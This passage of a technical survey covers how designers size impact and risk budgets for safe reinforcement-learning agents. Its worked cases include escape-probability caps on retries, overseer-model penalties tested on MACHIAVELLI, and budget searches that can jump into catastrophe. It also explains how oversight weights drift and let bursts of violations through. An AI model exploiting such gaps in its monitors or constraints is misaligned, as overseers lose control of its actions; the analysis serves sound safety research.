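Whoever sets the budget should also state whether its period includes training. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four constrained methods throughout training. In the speed-limit task for a humanoid robot, all four met the limit at the end, but three had exceeded it earlier. One of them, P3O, exceeded the limit of 25 by an average of more than 25 over training. Exceeding the limit during training doesn't matter in simulation but would on a real robot. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the average cost over all of training. They acknowledge that this average can't distinguish a steady run from one that swings between very safe and very unsafe behaviour.

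### Limiting the number of attempts

A designer can also limit exposure by capping how often an agent may try. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models an agent that keeps attempting a task. Each attempt can end the run with success, with a safe stop such as calling for help, or with an "escape", an action whose effects go beyond the agent's approved limits. Otherwise the agent tries again. Let e be the chance of escape at each attempt and h the chance that the run ends in any way. If both stay constant, the probability of an escape within K attempts is

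(e/h)[1 − (1 − h)^K].

Setting this equal to a tolerance ε and solving for K gives the largest permissible number of attempts:

K = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down.

Suppose each attempt to fetch a jammed box has an 8% chance of success, a 1.9% chance that the robot stops and calls for help, and a 0.1% chance that it drives out through the dock. Then the chance of driving out on each attempt is e = 0.001, and the chance that the run ends in any of these three ways is h = 0.1. If the tolerated probability of driving out during a run is 0.5%, the robot may make up to six attempts. With no cap on attempts, this probability levels off at e/h = 1%, because the other 99% of runs end in success or a call for help.

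If the box is impossible to fetch, h falls to 0.02. The cap falls only to five attempts, but without a cap the probability that the robot eventually drives out rises to 5%. If the robot also never called for help, it would be certain to drive out eventually. Making safe stops more likely therefore reduces the total risk even if each attempt is just as dangerous.

If N agents act independently and each escapes with probability F, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − (1 − F)^N. With 100 robots and F = 0.5%, this is about 39%. If the robots share a fault, the chance could be anywhere between 0.5% and 50%.

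The algebra is correct, but it relies on a strong assumption that the probabilities stay constant. Bouke stresses that the cap depends on the model and is "not a guarantee". If failed attempts lead the robot to try riskier manoeuvres, e rises and six attempts are too many. Changing the cap may also change how an agent behaves if it knows how many attempts remain.

Data are also scarce. None of the 102 published evaluations of agent safety that Bouke examined reported everything needed to estimate the probabilities, and 79 did not distinguish running out of budget from failing the task. For now, the formula is more useful for showing how retries and safe stops affect risk than for setting an exact cap.

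### A violation rate in place of a penalty weight

None of these limits specifies how to make an agent comply. Overman and Bayati propose Calibrated Collective Oversight, in which the designer sets a tolerated violation rate α and the method finds the penalty weight λ during use.

At each step, the main agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility U. A group of overseers, which can be smaller models, also scores every action. The penalty Δ adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a safe baseline action, much as AUP does with Q-values. The agent takes the action with the highest U − λΔ and then observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean a violation. The method then updates the weight:

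λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α).

η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01, so one violation in ten steps leaves λ where it started. If violations are more frequent, λ rises and the agent becomes more cautious.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Let λ̄ be a weight at which the agent always chooses the baseline. The baseline causes no loss, so λ can only fall or stay level once it reaches λ̄, and it never exceeds λ̄ + η. After t + 1 steps, the total change in λ equals η times the amount by which the total loss exceeds α(t + 1). A ceiling on λ is therefore also a ceiling on the total loss, which gives

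average loss ≤ α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1]/(t + 1),

where λ₀ is the starting weight. The result holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses. It rests on these assumptions:

- The baseline action is always available and never causes a loss.
- Every other action has a penalty above zero.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The method observes each loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, right after the action.
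- The starting weight is at most λ̄ + η.

The first assumption can fail even for a robot whose baseline is to stop, because stopping in front of a moving forklift may cause a collision. The second depends on the overseers, because no penalty weight will deter a harmful action that none of them can distinguish from the baseline.

If the penalty for harmful actions is only slightly higher than for the baseline, the guarantee still holds but requires a larger penalty weight. Suppose no action improves on the baseline's utility by more than B, and every harmful action has a penalty of at least κ. A weight of B/κ then prevents all harm. With B = 1, the weight is 2 if κ = 0.5, but 100 if κ = 0.01.

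Overman and Bayati also extend the bound to losses that are observed late or with errors. A delay of up to D steps adds at most D/(t + 1) to the bound, and random errors that average to zero add a term that shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of steps. The effect of systematic errors doesn't shrink. If a judge misses half of all violations, keeping the recorded rate at 10% allows a true rate of 20%.

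### Results in text games and a gridworld

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based adventure games in which the profitable choice is sometimes unethical. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, and five overseers based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each checked for one kind of problem, such as dishonesty or harm. The baseline was the available action with the fewest violations. Each run started with λ = 0 and η = 0.1 and lasted 100 steps. The table shows averages over ten runs.

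| Setting | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

The rates were close to the targets, much closer than the theorem requires. If λ̄ were 1, the bound after 100 steps would allow 11 percentage points more than the target. A 15% target didn't measurably reduce reward in the first game, but reduced it by about a fifth in the second. The theorem doesn't strictly cover these runs, because the loss was the number of violations beyond those of the least bad option and could exceed 1. Another Sonnet 4.5 call counted the violations, so the rates also depend on that model's judgment.

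A gridworld experiment compared the adaptive method with AUP at a fixed weight. The agent crossed a field where animals were plentiful in summer and sparse in winter, and a step counted as a violation if it harmed any animal. When both methods had a violation rate of about 22.5%, the adaptive agent earned a reward of 70 and the fixed-weight agent earned 62. The adaptive agent's violation rate also varied much less between runs.

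In a comparison of single 70-step walks, the adaptive agent did less harm in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19). Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off because the agent explored more when the danger was lower. Its total harm was slightly higher, though (116 against 107). The target limited how often harm occurred, and the size of each harm had no effect on λ.

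The winter result also shows that α acts as both a quota and a limit. Every clean step lowers λ, so the agent becomes less cautious until violations return. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, suppose no harmful action is available for 10,000 steps. λ then falls from 0 to −100, and a negative λ favours actions that the overseers score differently from the baseline. If harmful actions then become available, the agent could commit over 1,100 violations in a row before λ reaches a safe value of 1, and its average violation rate would still satisfy the theorem. Keeping λ from falling below zero, as Overman and Bayati do in another experiment, would reduce this to 12 violations without weakening the bound.

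### Why rare catastrophes need another kind of limit

With a safe weight of 1, a starting weight of 0 and η = 0.1, the bound adds 11/(t + 1) to the target rate. If the target is one in 10,000, this extra term takes about 110,000 steps to shrink to the size of the target. By then, the theorem allows 22 violations, 11 from the target and 11 from the time λ takes to adjust.

A larger η shortens the adjustment. At η = 1, the extra allowance is 2 violations instead of 11. Starting at λ̄ + η removes the extra allowance, but the designer would have to know λ̄ in advance, and λ would still drift down. With η = 0.1 and the same target, λ would return to λ̄ after 10,000 clean steps and then keep falling until a violation pushed it back up. Because only losses raise λ, the method can control the rate of a harm only if that harm occurs.

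That is acceptable for scratched boxes. They are common enough to keep λ up to date, someone can count them at the end of a shift, and the warehouse can tolerate the ones that occur while λ adjusts. It is not acceptable when the racking could collapse onto people below. With a target of one collapse in a million steps, the method would get no relevant feedback until the first collapse, and no number of later steps without a collapse would make up for it. Overman and Bayati say that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should complement monitoring of individual actions.

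## Finding the size without passing through a catastrophe

The warehouse team could base a risk budget on a level of harm people already tolerate. A designer who limits attainable-utility impact rarely has such a figure and may have to search for one. The obvious method is to start with a budget so small that the agent does nothing, then raise it until the agent completes its task.

This start is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Lindner and colleagues note that this is unlikely for an agent driving a car on a highway.

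### How a search can miss the useful range

Armstrong and Levinstein considered the same search in the penalty form, where the designer starts with a very large penalty weight and gradually lowers it. This didn't seem especially safe to them, because a designer who doesn't know the right weight also doesn't know how fast to approach it. The AI might do nothing through a million reductions and become dangerous at the next one.

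They also feared that no weight might be safe. People might report and discuss the mere fact that the AI had done something, and this could affect economic policy or the future of AI research. Every useful action would then have a large impact. They therefore looked for ways to exempt a chosen effect from the penalty, such as the content of a message, although the message could still be dangerous.

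Lindner and colleagues add that a search with a fixed step might always jump from a λ that leaves the agent idle to one that makes it unsafe, and that other common tuning procedures have the same flaw. The warehouse robot shows how this happens. Its choice among the four plans depends on the setting as follows:

| Plan chosen | Budget b | Penalty weight λ | 1/λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | Below 1 | Above 0.5 | Below 2 |
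| Sort one shelf | 1 to 3 | 0.125 to 0.5 | 2 to 8 |
| Rearrange an aisle | 3 to 5 | Never | Never |
| Rebuild the warehouse | 5 or more | Below 0.125 | Above 8 |

A designer who lowers λ from 10 in steps of 0.1 will find the range in which the robot sorts the shelf. If the impact software reports numbers ten times larger for the same actions, that range becomes 0.0125 to 0.05. The robot then stays idle at all hundred settings from 10 down to 0.1 and rebuilds the warehouse at the next setting, 0.

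A fixed step in λ becomes a larger proportional change as λ approaches zero. Halving λ each time keeps the proportional change constant. The useful range for 1/λ runs from 2 to 8, a factor of 4, so a search that starts below 2 and doubles 1/λ each time can't jump over it. Changing units moves both ends of the range but leaves the factor at 4.

Sometimes no range of λ is useful. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The reaction that produces the least waste for a given output may release mostly toxic waste, while another releases more waste, but harmless waste. With a high λ the plant doesn't operate, and with a low λ it may poison its surroundings.

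### The α-buffer theorem

In the 2020 post on choosing a budget's size, TurnTrout worked out when a careful search is sure to reach a satisfactory plan before a catastrophic one. In the post, R stands for 1/λ, which rises as the designer loosens the restraint.

The settings are **α-buffered**, for some α > 0, if the lowest 1/λ at which a catastrophe could be the best plan is at least 1 + α times the 1/λ by which satisfactory plans have appeared. With α = 1, for example, the designer can raise 1/λ by any factor less than 2 at each step without jumping from idleness to catastrophe.

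The theorem needs four numbers, with utility on a scale from 0 to 1:

- I_sat, the highest impact of any satisfactory plan
- I_cat, the lowest impact of any catastrophic plan
- u_hi, the utility of the best satisfactory plan
- u_lo, the utility of the worst satisfactory plan

When working out I_sat, the designer can ignore any plan that another plan beats on utility without having more impact. The settings are α-buffered if either of these conditions holds:

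Simple: (I_cat / I_sat) × (u_hi − u_lo) ≥ 1 + α

Refined: [(I_cat − I_sat) / I_sat] × [(u_hi − u_lo) / (1 − u_lo)] ≥ 1 + α

The proof rests on a comparison between two plans. If plan B has more utility and more impact than plan A, the agent prefers B once

1/λ > (I_B − I_A) / (u_B − u_A).

The robot's choice between two plans depends on the extra impact per unit of extra utility. In the warehouse, rebuilding scores higher than idling once 1/λ exceeds 5. But the robot can already get 0.5 utility by sorting the shelf, and rebuilding adds another 0.5 for 4 more units of impact. Rebuilding therefore scores highest only when 1/λ exceeds 4/0.5 = 8.

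The best satisfactory plan has at most I_sat more impact than any plan whose utility is u_lo or less, and at least u_hi − u_lo more utility, so the agent prefers it once 1/λ exceeds I_sat/(u_hi − u_lo). Above that threshold, the agent never chooses a plan with a less than satisfactory score.

A catastrophe has at least I_cat more impact than doing nothing and at most 1 more utility, so it can't be the best plan until 1/λ reaches I_cat. Dividing I_cat by the previous value gives the simple condition. Comparing the catastrophe with the worst satisfactory plan instead raises the lowest 1/λ at which the catastrophe could be best to (I_cat − I_sat)/(1 − u_lo), which gives the refined condition.

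### The worked case

In TurnTrout's example, every catastrophe has at least 10 times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by 0.3 in utility. The simple ratio is 10 × 0.3 = 3, so α = 2. If the worst reasonable plan has a utility of 0.4, the refined ratio is 9 × 0.3/0.6 = 4.5.

The post calls this "4.5-buffering", but by its definition 1 + α = 4.5, so α = 3.5. The definition is applied correctly in one of the post's exercises, where utilities of 0.5 and 0.7 and an impact ratio of 10 give a refined ratio of 3.6 and α = 2.6.

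The same argument gives an even stronger bound if the designer compares the catastrophe with the best reasonable plan, whose utility is 0.7. The agent then can't prefer the catastrophe until 1/λ reaches 9 × I_sat/0.3, and the ratio is 9.

| Restraint and comparison | Ratio if catastrophes have 10 times the impact | Ratio if they have 3 times the impact |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, compared with doing nothing | 3 | 0.9 |
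| Penalty, compared with the worst reasonable plan | 4.5 | 1 |
| Penalty, compared with the best reasonable plan | 9 | 2 |
| Hard budget | 10 | 3 |

As TurnTrout notes in the comments, a hard budget has a simpler criterion. The agent can choose any reasonable plan once b reaches I_sat, and can't choose a catastrophe until b reaches I_cat. The ratio is therefore I_cat/I_sat, or 10 in this case, and the designer doesn't need to know any utilities.

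This holds only if the budget applies to every plan the agent carries out. Many constrained methods limit expected cost instead, and an agent can meet such a limit by randomizing. With a budget of 2 on *expected* impact, the warehouse robot's best policy would be to sort the shelf with probability 0.75 and rebuild the warehouse with probability 0.25. The expected impact is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2, and the expected utility is 0.625, compared with 0.5 for always sorting. An expected-impact budget has no buffer, because some chance of rebuilding becomes worthwhile as soon as b exceeds 1.

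The theorem can also fail to guarantee a buffer that exists. Sorting a shelf and rearranging an aisle might both count as satisfactory. Their utilities differ by only 0.1, and rebuilding has only 5/3 times the impact of rearranging. The simple ratio is then 0.17, so the theorem does not guarantee a buffer, even though the robot's true ratio under a penalty is 4.

### What the theorem takes for granted

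The designer can measure I_sat by running a shelf-sorting plan in a simulator. I_cat is much harder to find because it requires a lower bound on the impact of every catastrophe, including those nobody has thought of. The buffer shrinks quickly if the estimate is too high (see the last column of the table).

TurnTrout concedes that any argument about the impact ratio will be informal, but defends it as "informal reasoning about the right thing", which seems fair. Armstrong and Levinstein's fear that no safe range exists may still be right, but the theorem lets us state it as a question about the ratio. In the chemical plant, the toxic reaction has less measured impact than the harmless one, so the ratio is below 1. Chaotic environments can also lower the ratio. Lindner and colleagues observe that when ordinary movements change the environment unpredictably, nearly everything an agent does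 has a high impact under current measures.

The search also needs a safe first value. One of TurnTrout's exercises describes a team that has proved its settings are 1-buffered and plans to start at R = 1. The proof doesn't show that R = 1 is safe, because the buffer is relative. If the warehouse software reported impacts ten times smaller, rebuilding would be the best plan for any 1/λ above 0.8, and the robot would rebuild at the first setting.

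TurnTrout suggests starting R at the impact of making one paperclip and raising it by the same amount each time. This is much safer than changing λ by a fixed step. Going from one paperclip to two doubles the allowance, but going from 40 to 41 raises it by only 2.5%.

The proof also assumes that the set of plans stays the same and that the agent always finds the best one. A learning agent may miss a catastrophic plan at first and find it after more training at the same setting. A better planner might also find a catastrophic plan with a lower impact, so the team has to repeat the search for each new version of the agent.

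### One policy for many limits

Designers normally have to retrain the agent for each new budget, which tempts them to change the budget in large steps. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains a single policy that takes the cost limit as an input, so an operator can change the limit without retraining.

The method learns from data collected with policies at only a few limits. It predicts reward and cost by combining features of the situation with features of the limit, so it can make predictions for limits it has never tried. For each of many limits, it then calculates the action probabilities that earn the most predicted reward within that limit, and trains one network to reproduce them.

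The researchers tested limits from 10 to 70 in steps of 5, using simulated balls, cars, drones and ants. For comparison, they trained separate policies at fixed limits and blended the two nearest ones for limits in between. The table shows averages over four of the five tasks. Excess cost is the amount by which an episode's cost exceeds its limit, or zero if it stays within the limit.

| Method | Limits used in training | Reward | Excess cost |
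|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy | 20, 40, 60 | 552 | 0.69 |
| Blended policies | 20, 40, 60 | 501 | 16.7 |
| Blended policies | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 506 | 12.5 |

Much of the gap comes from a single drone task, in which the blend trained at three limits exceeded them by 48 on average. In the fifth task, with the ant, the blend was safer, with an excess of 0.22 against the new method's 3.13. Giving the limit to two standard algorithms as an extra input worked less well. Their average excess ranged from 2.8 to 23.7 across the five tasks, compared with 0.23 to 3.13 for the new method.

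Such a policy makes small steps easy, but its errors use up part of the buffer. An average excess of 0.69 over 13 limits could mean an excess of 9 at one limit and none at the others. If that limit were 10, the total would be 19, nearly twice what is permitted. Yao and colleagues prove that the excess shrinks as the number of training limits grows, but the proof assumes that the predictions can be separated into one part that depends on the situation and another that depends on the limit.

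The method also doesn't show which limit is safe. It gathers data at limits as high as 60, so a team that isn't sure 60 is safe should train only in simulation.

### Limits estimated from samples

Sometimes the environment contains information about the limit. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car in a foreign country with different traffic laws. In the paper's model, the agent observes a noisy sample of the limit at each step and averages the samples from recent episodes. The number of episodes in the average grows over time, which makes the estimate steadier, but the oldest data still drop out.

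The agent can act on a cautious or an optimistic version of this estimate. The limits are minimums, such as a minimum level of safety, so the cautious version adds a margin of error and the optimistic version subtracts it. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. For a problem with one limit, 100 states, 5 actions and 20 steps per episode, the formula requires about 8,600 visits to the same state and action, at the same step, to reduce the margin to a tenth of the largest possible limit. That would use most of a run of 10,000 episodes.

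Zuo and He prove that, with either version, total lost reward and total violation grow roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. In a run 100 times longer, the bound on total violation is therefore about 10 times higher, and the bound on average violation per episode is about a tenth as high. The cautious version reduces violations but loses more reward. A designer can also blend the two versions, but the proofs cover only the unblended ones.

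These guarantees suit small violations that an agent can commit while it learns, and they depend on the environment supplying samples of the limit. Speed signs provide such samples on roads, but nothing in a warehouse shows how many paperclips' worth of impact would be catastrophic, and the most direct way to sample I_cat would be to cause a catastrophe.

### Limits that loosen during training

A designer who guesses several limits may find that no policy satisfies them all. In *Resilient Constrained Learning*, Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023) let training loosen the initial limits, subject to a penalty that the designer sets. Training loosens each limit until the added penalty for loosening it slightly more would equal the gain in performance. The gain per unit of loosening is the limit's **shadow price**.

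With one impact budget and a quadratic cost, the agent chooses its plan and the amount of loosening r together to maximize

u − (β/2)r², subject to I ≤ b + r.

Here β sets how heavily loosening a limit is penalized. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) gives the solution as r = λ/β, where λ is the multiplier, or shadow price. A limit with twice the shadow price therefore loosens twice as much. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) notes, for a similar method of fine-tuning language models, that the original limits return as β goes to infinity.

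Hounie and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers trained jointly on data from many clients. Each client's loss had to stay close to the average, which was hard for clients with many images from rare classes, and training loosened the limit most for them. The researchers ranked the clients by accuracy with and without loosening, then compared equal ranks. Loosening raised accuracy at 77% to 94% of ranks, by at most 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points, but lowered it by 9.1 to 23.3 points at the worst-affected ranks.

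In another experiment, a classifier of handwritten digits had to tolerate rotation, shifting and scaling, with the same limit for each. On shifted digits, the fixed limits lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 93.7%, while adjustable limits raised it to 95.2%. Adjustable limits also did better than fixed limits or no limits on the other four versions of the digits.

*Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2024) extends the approach to agents that act over time. In one simulation, a robot earned reward for time spent in one area but also had to spend a minimum amount of time in each of two others, and the minimums were deliberately set too high for it to meet. With these limits fixed, the robot never monitored the area that earned reward. With adjustable limits, it divided its time among all three areas, and a higher penalty for loosening the limits kept them closer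 to their original values. The paper also proves that the average reward shortfall and the average violation of the adjusted limits shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of training steps.

That is a sensible way to divide a robot's time, but it is dangerous for a limit meant to prevent catastrophe. Training loosens a limit most where the agent gains most by breaking it, and it measures that gain with the same reward function the limit was supposed to guard against. Suppose the warehouse robot starts with b = 2. Rearranging the aisle requires r = 1 and gains 0.1, while rebuilding requires r = 3 and gains 0.5. The robot sorts the shelf if β is above 0.2, rearranges the aisle if β is between 0.1 and 0.2, and rebuilds if β is below 0.1.

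The designer has to find a safe β instead of a safe b. Multiplying the task reward by 10 also multiplies both thresholds by 10, so the budget is no longer independent of the reward scale. Hounie and colleagues point out that if the cost of loosening is linear instead of quadratic, the method is equivalent to a fixed penalty weight, unless the agent stays strictly within its original limits.

Software can also loosen a limit without anyone intending it. Many programs enforce a budget by raising a multiplier until the agent complies, and some cap the multiplier to keep training stable. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) shows that a cap is equivalent to loosening some of the limits, usually only a few. If a program enforced b = 2 with a multiplier capped at 0.1, the robot would rebuild the warehouse, because deterring it takes a multiplier of at least 0.125.

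### A search protocol

Suppose the team wants a hard budget for each plan. It finds that sorting shelves has an impact of 40 paperclips, and its most cautious estimate of the smallest catastrophe's impact is 400.

The team should first check that the robot can safely do nothing, then start the budget at one paperclip. The team should measure the unit before the search and keep it fixed throughout.

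**Step ratio.** Doubling the budget takes the team from 1 to 64 in six increases. The robot can sort shelves once the budget reaches 40, so a search that doubles will always stop below 80, and the estimate of 400 could be five times too high without the search reaching a catastrophe. Raising the budget by 20% at a time would keep the final value below 48 and raise that factor from five to more than eight, but it would take 21 increases. A team that uses a penalty can apply the same steps to 1/λ, with the theorem's ratio in place of 10.

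Lindner and colleagues recommend testing in a series of environments that increasingly resemble the real one, including replays of past data and deliberately extreme inputs. The warehouse team could run the search in a simulator, then in an empty aisle and then during a supervised shift. Each stage should start again from a low budget and go no higher than the budget at which the previous stage stopped. The simulator must also make catastrophes possible, because if its walls are unbreakable, the team can't discover that the robot would tear them down.

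Before the search begins, the team should write down how much work is enough, then stop at the first budget that lets the robot do that much. Raising the budget further to get a few more shelves sorted reduces the margin between the budget and a catastrophe. The team should also set a ceiling on the budget, such as 100 paperclips, which is a quarter of the estimated catastrophic impact. If the robot still isn't useful at the ceiling, the team should change the task or the impact measure instead of raising the budget.

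**Warning signs.** The team should return to the previous value if it sees any of the following, and stay there until someone has explained it:

- The robot's measured impact suddenly jumps, for example from 3 paperclips under a budget of 32 to 60 under a budget of 64.
- Each extra unit of budget starts to gain more reward than the one before. Ding and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward has diminishing returns when limits apply to expected totals. With a limit on each plan, a rise can mean that a new kind of plan has come within reach. In the original warehouse example, the gain per unit is 0.5 for sorting the shelf, 0.05 for moving on to the aisle and 0.2 for moving on to rebuilding.
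- The multiplier keeps rising or stays at its cap.
- Training runs that differ only in their random seed produce an idle robot in some cases and a very active one in others.
- Recorded actions no longer have the same measured impact as they did at the start of the search.

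## Setting several budgets in one agent

Suppose the warehouse robot now has three limits. First, no plan may have an impact above 2. Second, no plan may be more than ten times as likely as it is under the reference policy, which imitates the human crew. This is a max-divergence limit of 2.3 nats. Third, the robot may average at most ten dock accidents per 10,000 shifts.

The reference policy sorts a shelf on about 60% of shifts, rearranges an aisle on 39%, stays idle on 1%, and rebuilds the warehouse on one shift in a million.

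| Plan | Task utility | Impact | Divergence if the robot always chooses it (nats) | Dock accidents per 10,000 shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 0 | 0 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Sort one shelf | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rearrange an aisle | 0.6 | 3 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Rebuild the warehouse | 1.0 | 5 | 13.8 | 200 |
| Limit | none | 2 | 2.3 | 10 |

The robot always sorts the shelf. The team compares each column with its own limit, so it doesn't have to decide how many nats equal one accident. Changing one measure's units affects only that measure's limit. A single penalized score would need a weight for each column. Even then, as Ding and colleagues point out, combining several requirements into one reward doesn't guarantee that the agent meets each of them.

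### When no policy meets every limit

Separate limits can still be too strict in combination. If three limits each allow 90% of useful plans and their rejections are independent, about 73% of useful plans pass all three. If each limit rejects a different 10%, only 70% pass. With ten such limits, about 35% pass in the independent case and none pass in the other.

Often the only plan left is the no-op, and a divergence limit can exclude that too. The crew is rarely idle for a whole shift, so a robot that is always idle diverges from the reference policy by 4.6 nats. Suppose the team cuts the accident limit to 0.4 per 10,000 shifts. Sorting the shelf has an accident rate of 0.5, so the robot would have to stay idle on some shifts. The divergence limit allows it to be idle on at most 10% of shifts, and sorting on the other 90% gives a rate of 0.45, which is still above the accident limit, so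 no policy meets all three limits.

Loosening the divergence limit to 3.0 nats would let the robot stay idle on 20% of shifts, which is just enough. If stopping is safe, exempting idling from the limit would be better because the robot would always have a permitted fallback.

In a small environment, the team can test for such conflicts before training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a limit on an expected discounted total is linear in the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state. A linear program solver can therefore either find an occupancy measure that satisfies every limit or prove that none exists. KL limits are not linear, but they are convex, so a convex solver can handle them. The team should also require a minimum task reward, because otherwise a policy that does nothing can pass the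 test.

Larger environments allow only a weaker test. The team can switch off the task reward and train the agent to minimize its worst ratio of cost to limit. If every ratio falls to 1 or below, the limits are compatible. If one stays above 1, either the limits conflict or the training failed. Ding and colleagues add that the limits used in training may differ from those a real robot faces, so a successful test in a simulator doesn't show that the robot's limits are compatible.

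### Finding the budget that binds

When the robot does less than the team hoped, the team needs to know which limit caused it. A limit on an expected total is binding if the agent uses all of its allowance and the shadow price is above zero. Suppose the impact limit applied to the average over many shifts. The robot would then alternate between sorting a shelf and rearranging an aisle, with an average impact of exactly 2, and allowing one more unit of impact would raise task utility by 0.05.

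These signs can mislead when a limit applies to each plan. In the table, the robot uses only half of its impact allowance, and raising the limit to 2.5 would gain nothing. Only the removal test shows that the impact limit is binding, because without that limit the robot would rearrange the aisle on almost every shift. Removing the divergence limit, the accident limit or both would change nothing.

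A limit that seems unnecessary in this test may still be a useful backup. If faulty software disabled the impact limit, the divergence limit would keep the robot from rebuilding the warehouse more than once in 100,000 shifts. If the team had already removed the divergence limit, the robot could rebuild on about 4% of shifts and still average ten accidents per 10,000. The team should therefore also simulate removing limits in pairs.

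Correlated measures can make a limit redundant. The reference policy has about 0.9 accidents per 10,000 shifts, and a policy within the divergence limit can have at most ten times as many, or about nine, so the accident limit of ten has no effect. But if a new ramp at the dock doubled the reference rate, the divergence limit would allow about 18 accidents, and the accident limit would matter again.

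The binding limit can also change during training. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan driving routes. It had to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the correct direction, each in 99% of scenes. Each limit had its own multiplier. At first the model mainly struggled to stay on the drivable area. After about 2,500 steps it had largely learned to do so, but it was colliding more often, and the multiplier for collisions rose sharply. A team that looked only at the early multipliers would have picked the wrong limit to loosen.

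Girgis and colleagues left out a limit on traffic-light violations because the model almost always obeyed the lights in preliminary tests. The trained model obeyed them in 99.8% of real test scenes but 98.6% of synthetic ones, which would have broken a 99% limit.

Multipliers are a fairly good but inexact guide to how much a constraint matters. *Learning Samples Importance* (2026) tested this by imposing new constraints on trained systems, and reports that constraints with larger predicted multipliers tended to change the best achievable result more. The pattern was clear for images of handwritten digits and weaker on FLORA-Bench, a benchmark of agent workflows, where a constraint's effect may also depend on the other constraints in force.

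### Starting from a shared reference

The team could avoid conflicting limits by basing them all on the same behaviour. It could run the crew-imitating policy for many simulated shifts, measure its average impact and accident rate, and set both limits slightly above those averages. That policy is also the reference for the divergence limit, so its own divergence is zero, and the team knows from the start that at least one useful policy meets all three limits.

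This works for limits on averages. If the team instead sets each limit at a level the reference policy meets on 95% of shifts, the policy might meet all three limits on only 85% of shifts.

The team can then loosen whichever limit has the highest shadow price, but the ranking depends on the units. Suppose raising the impact limit by one unit adds 0.1 to task reward and raising the divergence limit by one nat adds 0.03, so the impact limit has the higher shadow price. If the software starts reporting the same impacts as numbers ten times larger, that shadow price falls to 0.01 per unit, and the team would loosen the divergence limit instead.

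The team can avoid this problem by comparing the gains from loosening each limit by 10%. The gain is 0.02 for the impact limit, in either unit, and about 0.007 for the divergence limit. But this comparison treats 10% more impact as no worse than 10% more divergence or 10% more accidents, an exchange rate the team has chosen without considering what any of those increases would do.

*Counterfactual Programming for Optimal Control* (Chamon, Paternain and Ribeiro, 2020) makes the trade-off between limits and task performance explicit. Its algorithm loosens limits subject to a penalty that the designer sets in units of task performance. Resilient constrained learning later took a similar approach.

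The method can start from requirements that cannot all be met. In one example, Chamon and colleagues initially require a controller to bring a system to its target in one step without using any energy. The algorithm relaxes both requirements until they are compatible. The proof assumes smooth, convex functions, so it does not cover a choice among four warehouse plans.

If the team treats another unit of impact as equivalent to losing 0.05 in task reward, and another accident per 10,000 shifts as equivalent to losing 0.5, then it treats that accident as equivalent to ten units of impact. That may be reasonable if the accidents are scratched boxes. If they are injuries, a team may prefer to say only that they matter more than task reward or impact.

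### Ranking the limits

A **thresholded lexicographic** method needs only a priority order for the objectives and a threshold for each. The agent first compares its options on the most important objective, counting any value beyond the threshold as equal to the threshold. It then compares the options that tie for best on the next objective, and so on, using task reward to choose among any that are still tied at the end.

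The thresholds keep the agent useful. Without them, a robot that put accidents first would always stay idle, because no other plan has an accident rate of zero. With a threshold of ten accidents per 10,000 shifts, idling, sorting and rearranging all tie on accidents, so the robot chooses among them using its other objectives.

When the limits conflict, their order determines which one the robot will break, so the team knows this in advance. With the accident limit cut to 0.4, a robot that puts the accident limit first stays idle and breaks the divergence limit, while one that puts the divergence limit first and the accident limit second sorts the shelf and has slightly too many accidents.

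*Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021) applies several such rules to agents with a main task and a measure of impact. In one of its gridworlds, an agent that carries two bottles at once may drop one. Putting a threshold on impact could produce a good balance between delivering bottles and leaving none on the floor. But during learning, the agent sometimes stopped making progress because every way of finishing the task seemed too risky.

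They also found that these rules are sensitive to errors in the Q-values. Suppose a plan causes 9.9 accidents per 10,000 shifts and the limit is ten. If the robot overestimates the rate by 2%, it rejects the plan, however useful the plan is. The same error would barely change a weighted sum. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) examines this sensitivity to overestimation and a related problem, interference between the values an agent learns for different outcomes.

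*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that rank rewards without thresholds. They maximize one reward, then maximize the next without sacrificing any of the first. The paper proves that these algorithms converge to policies that respect the ranking, and also uses them to impose safety constraints.

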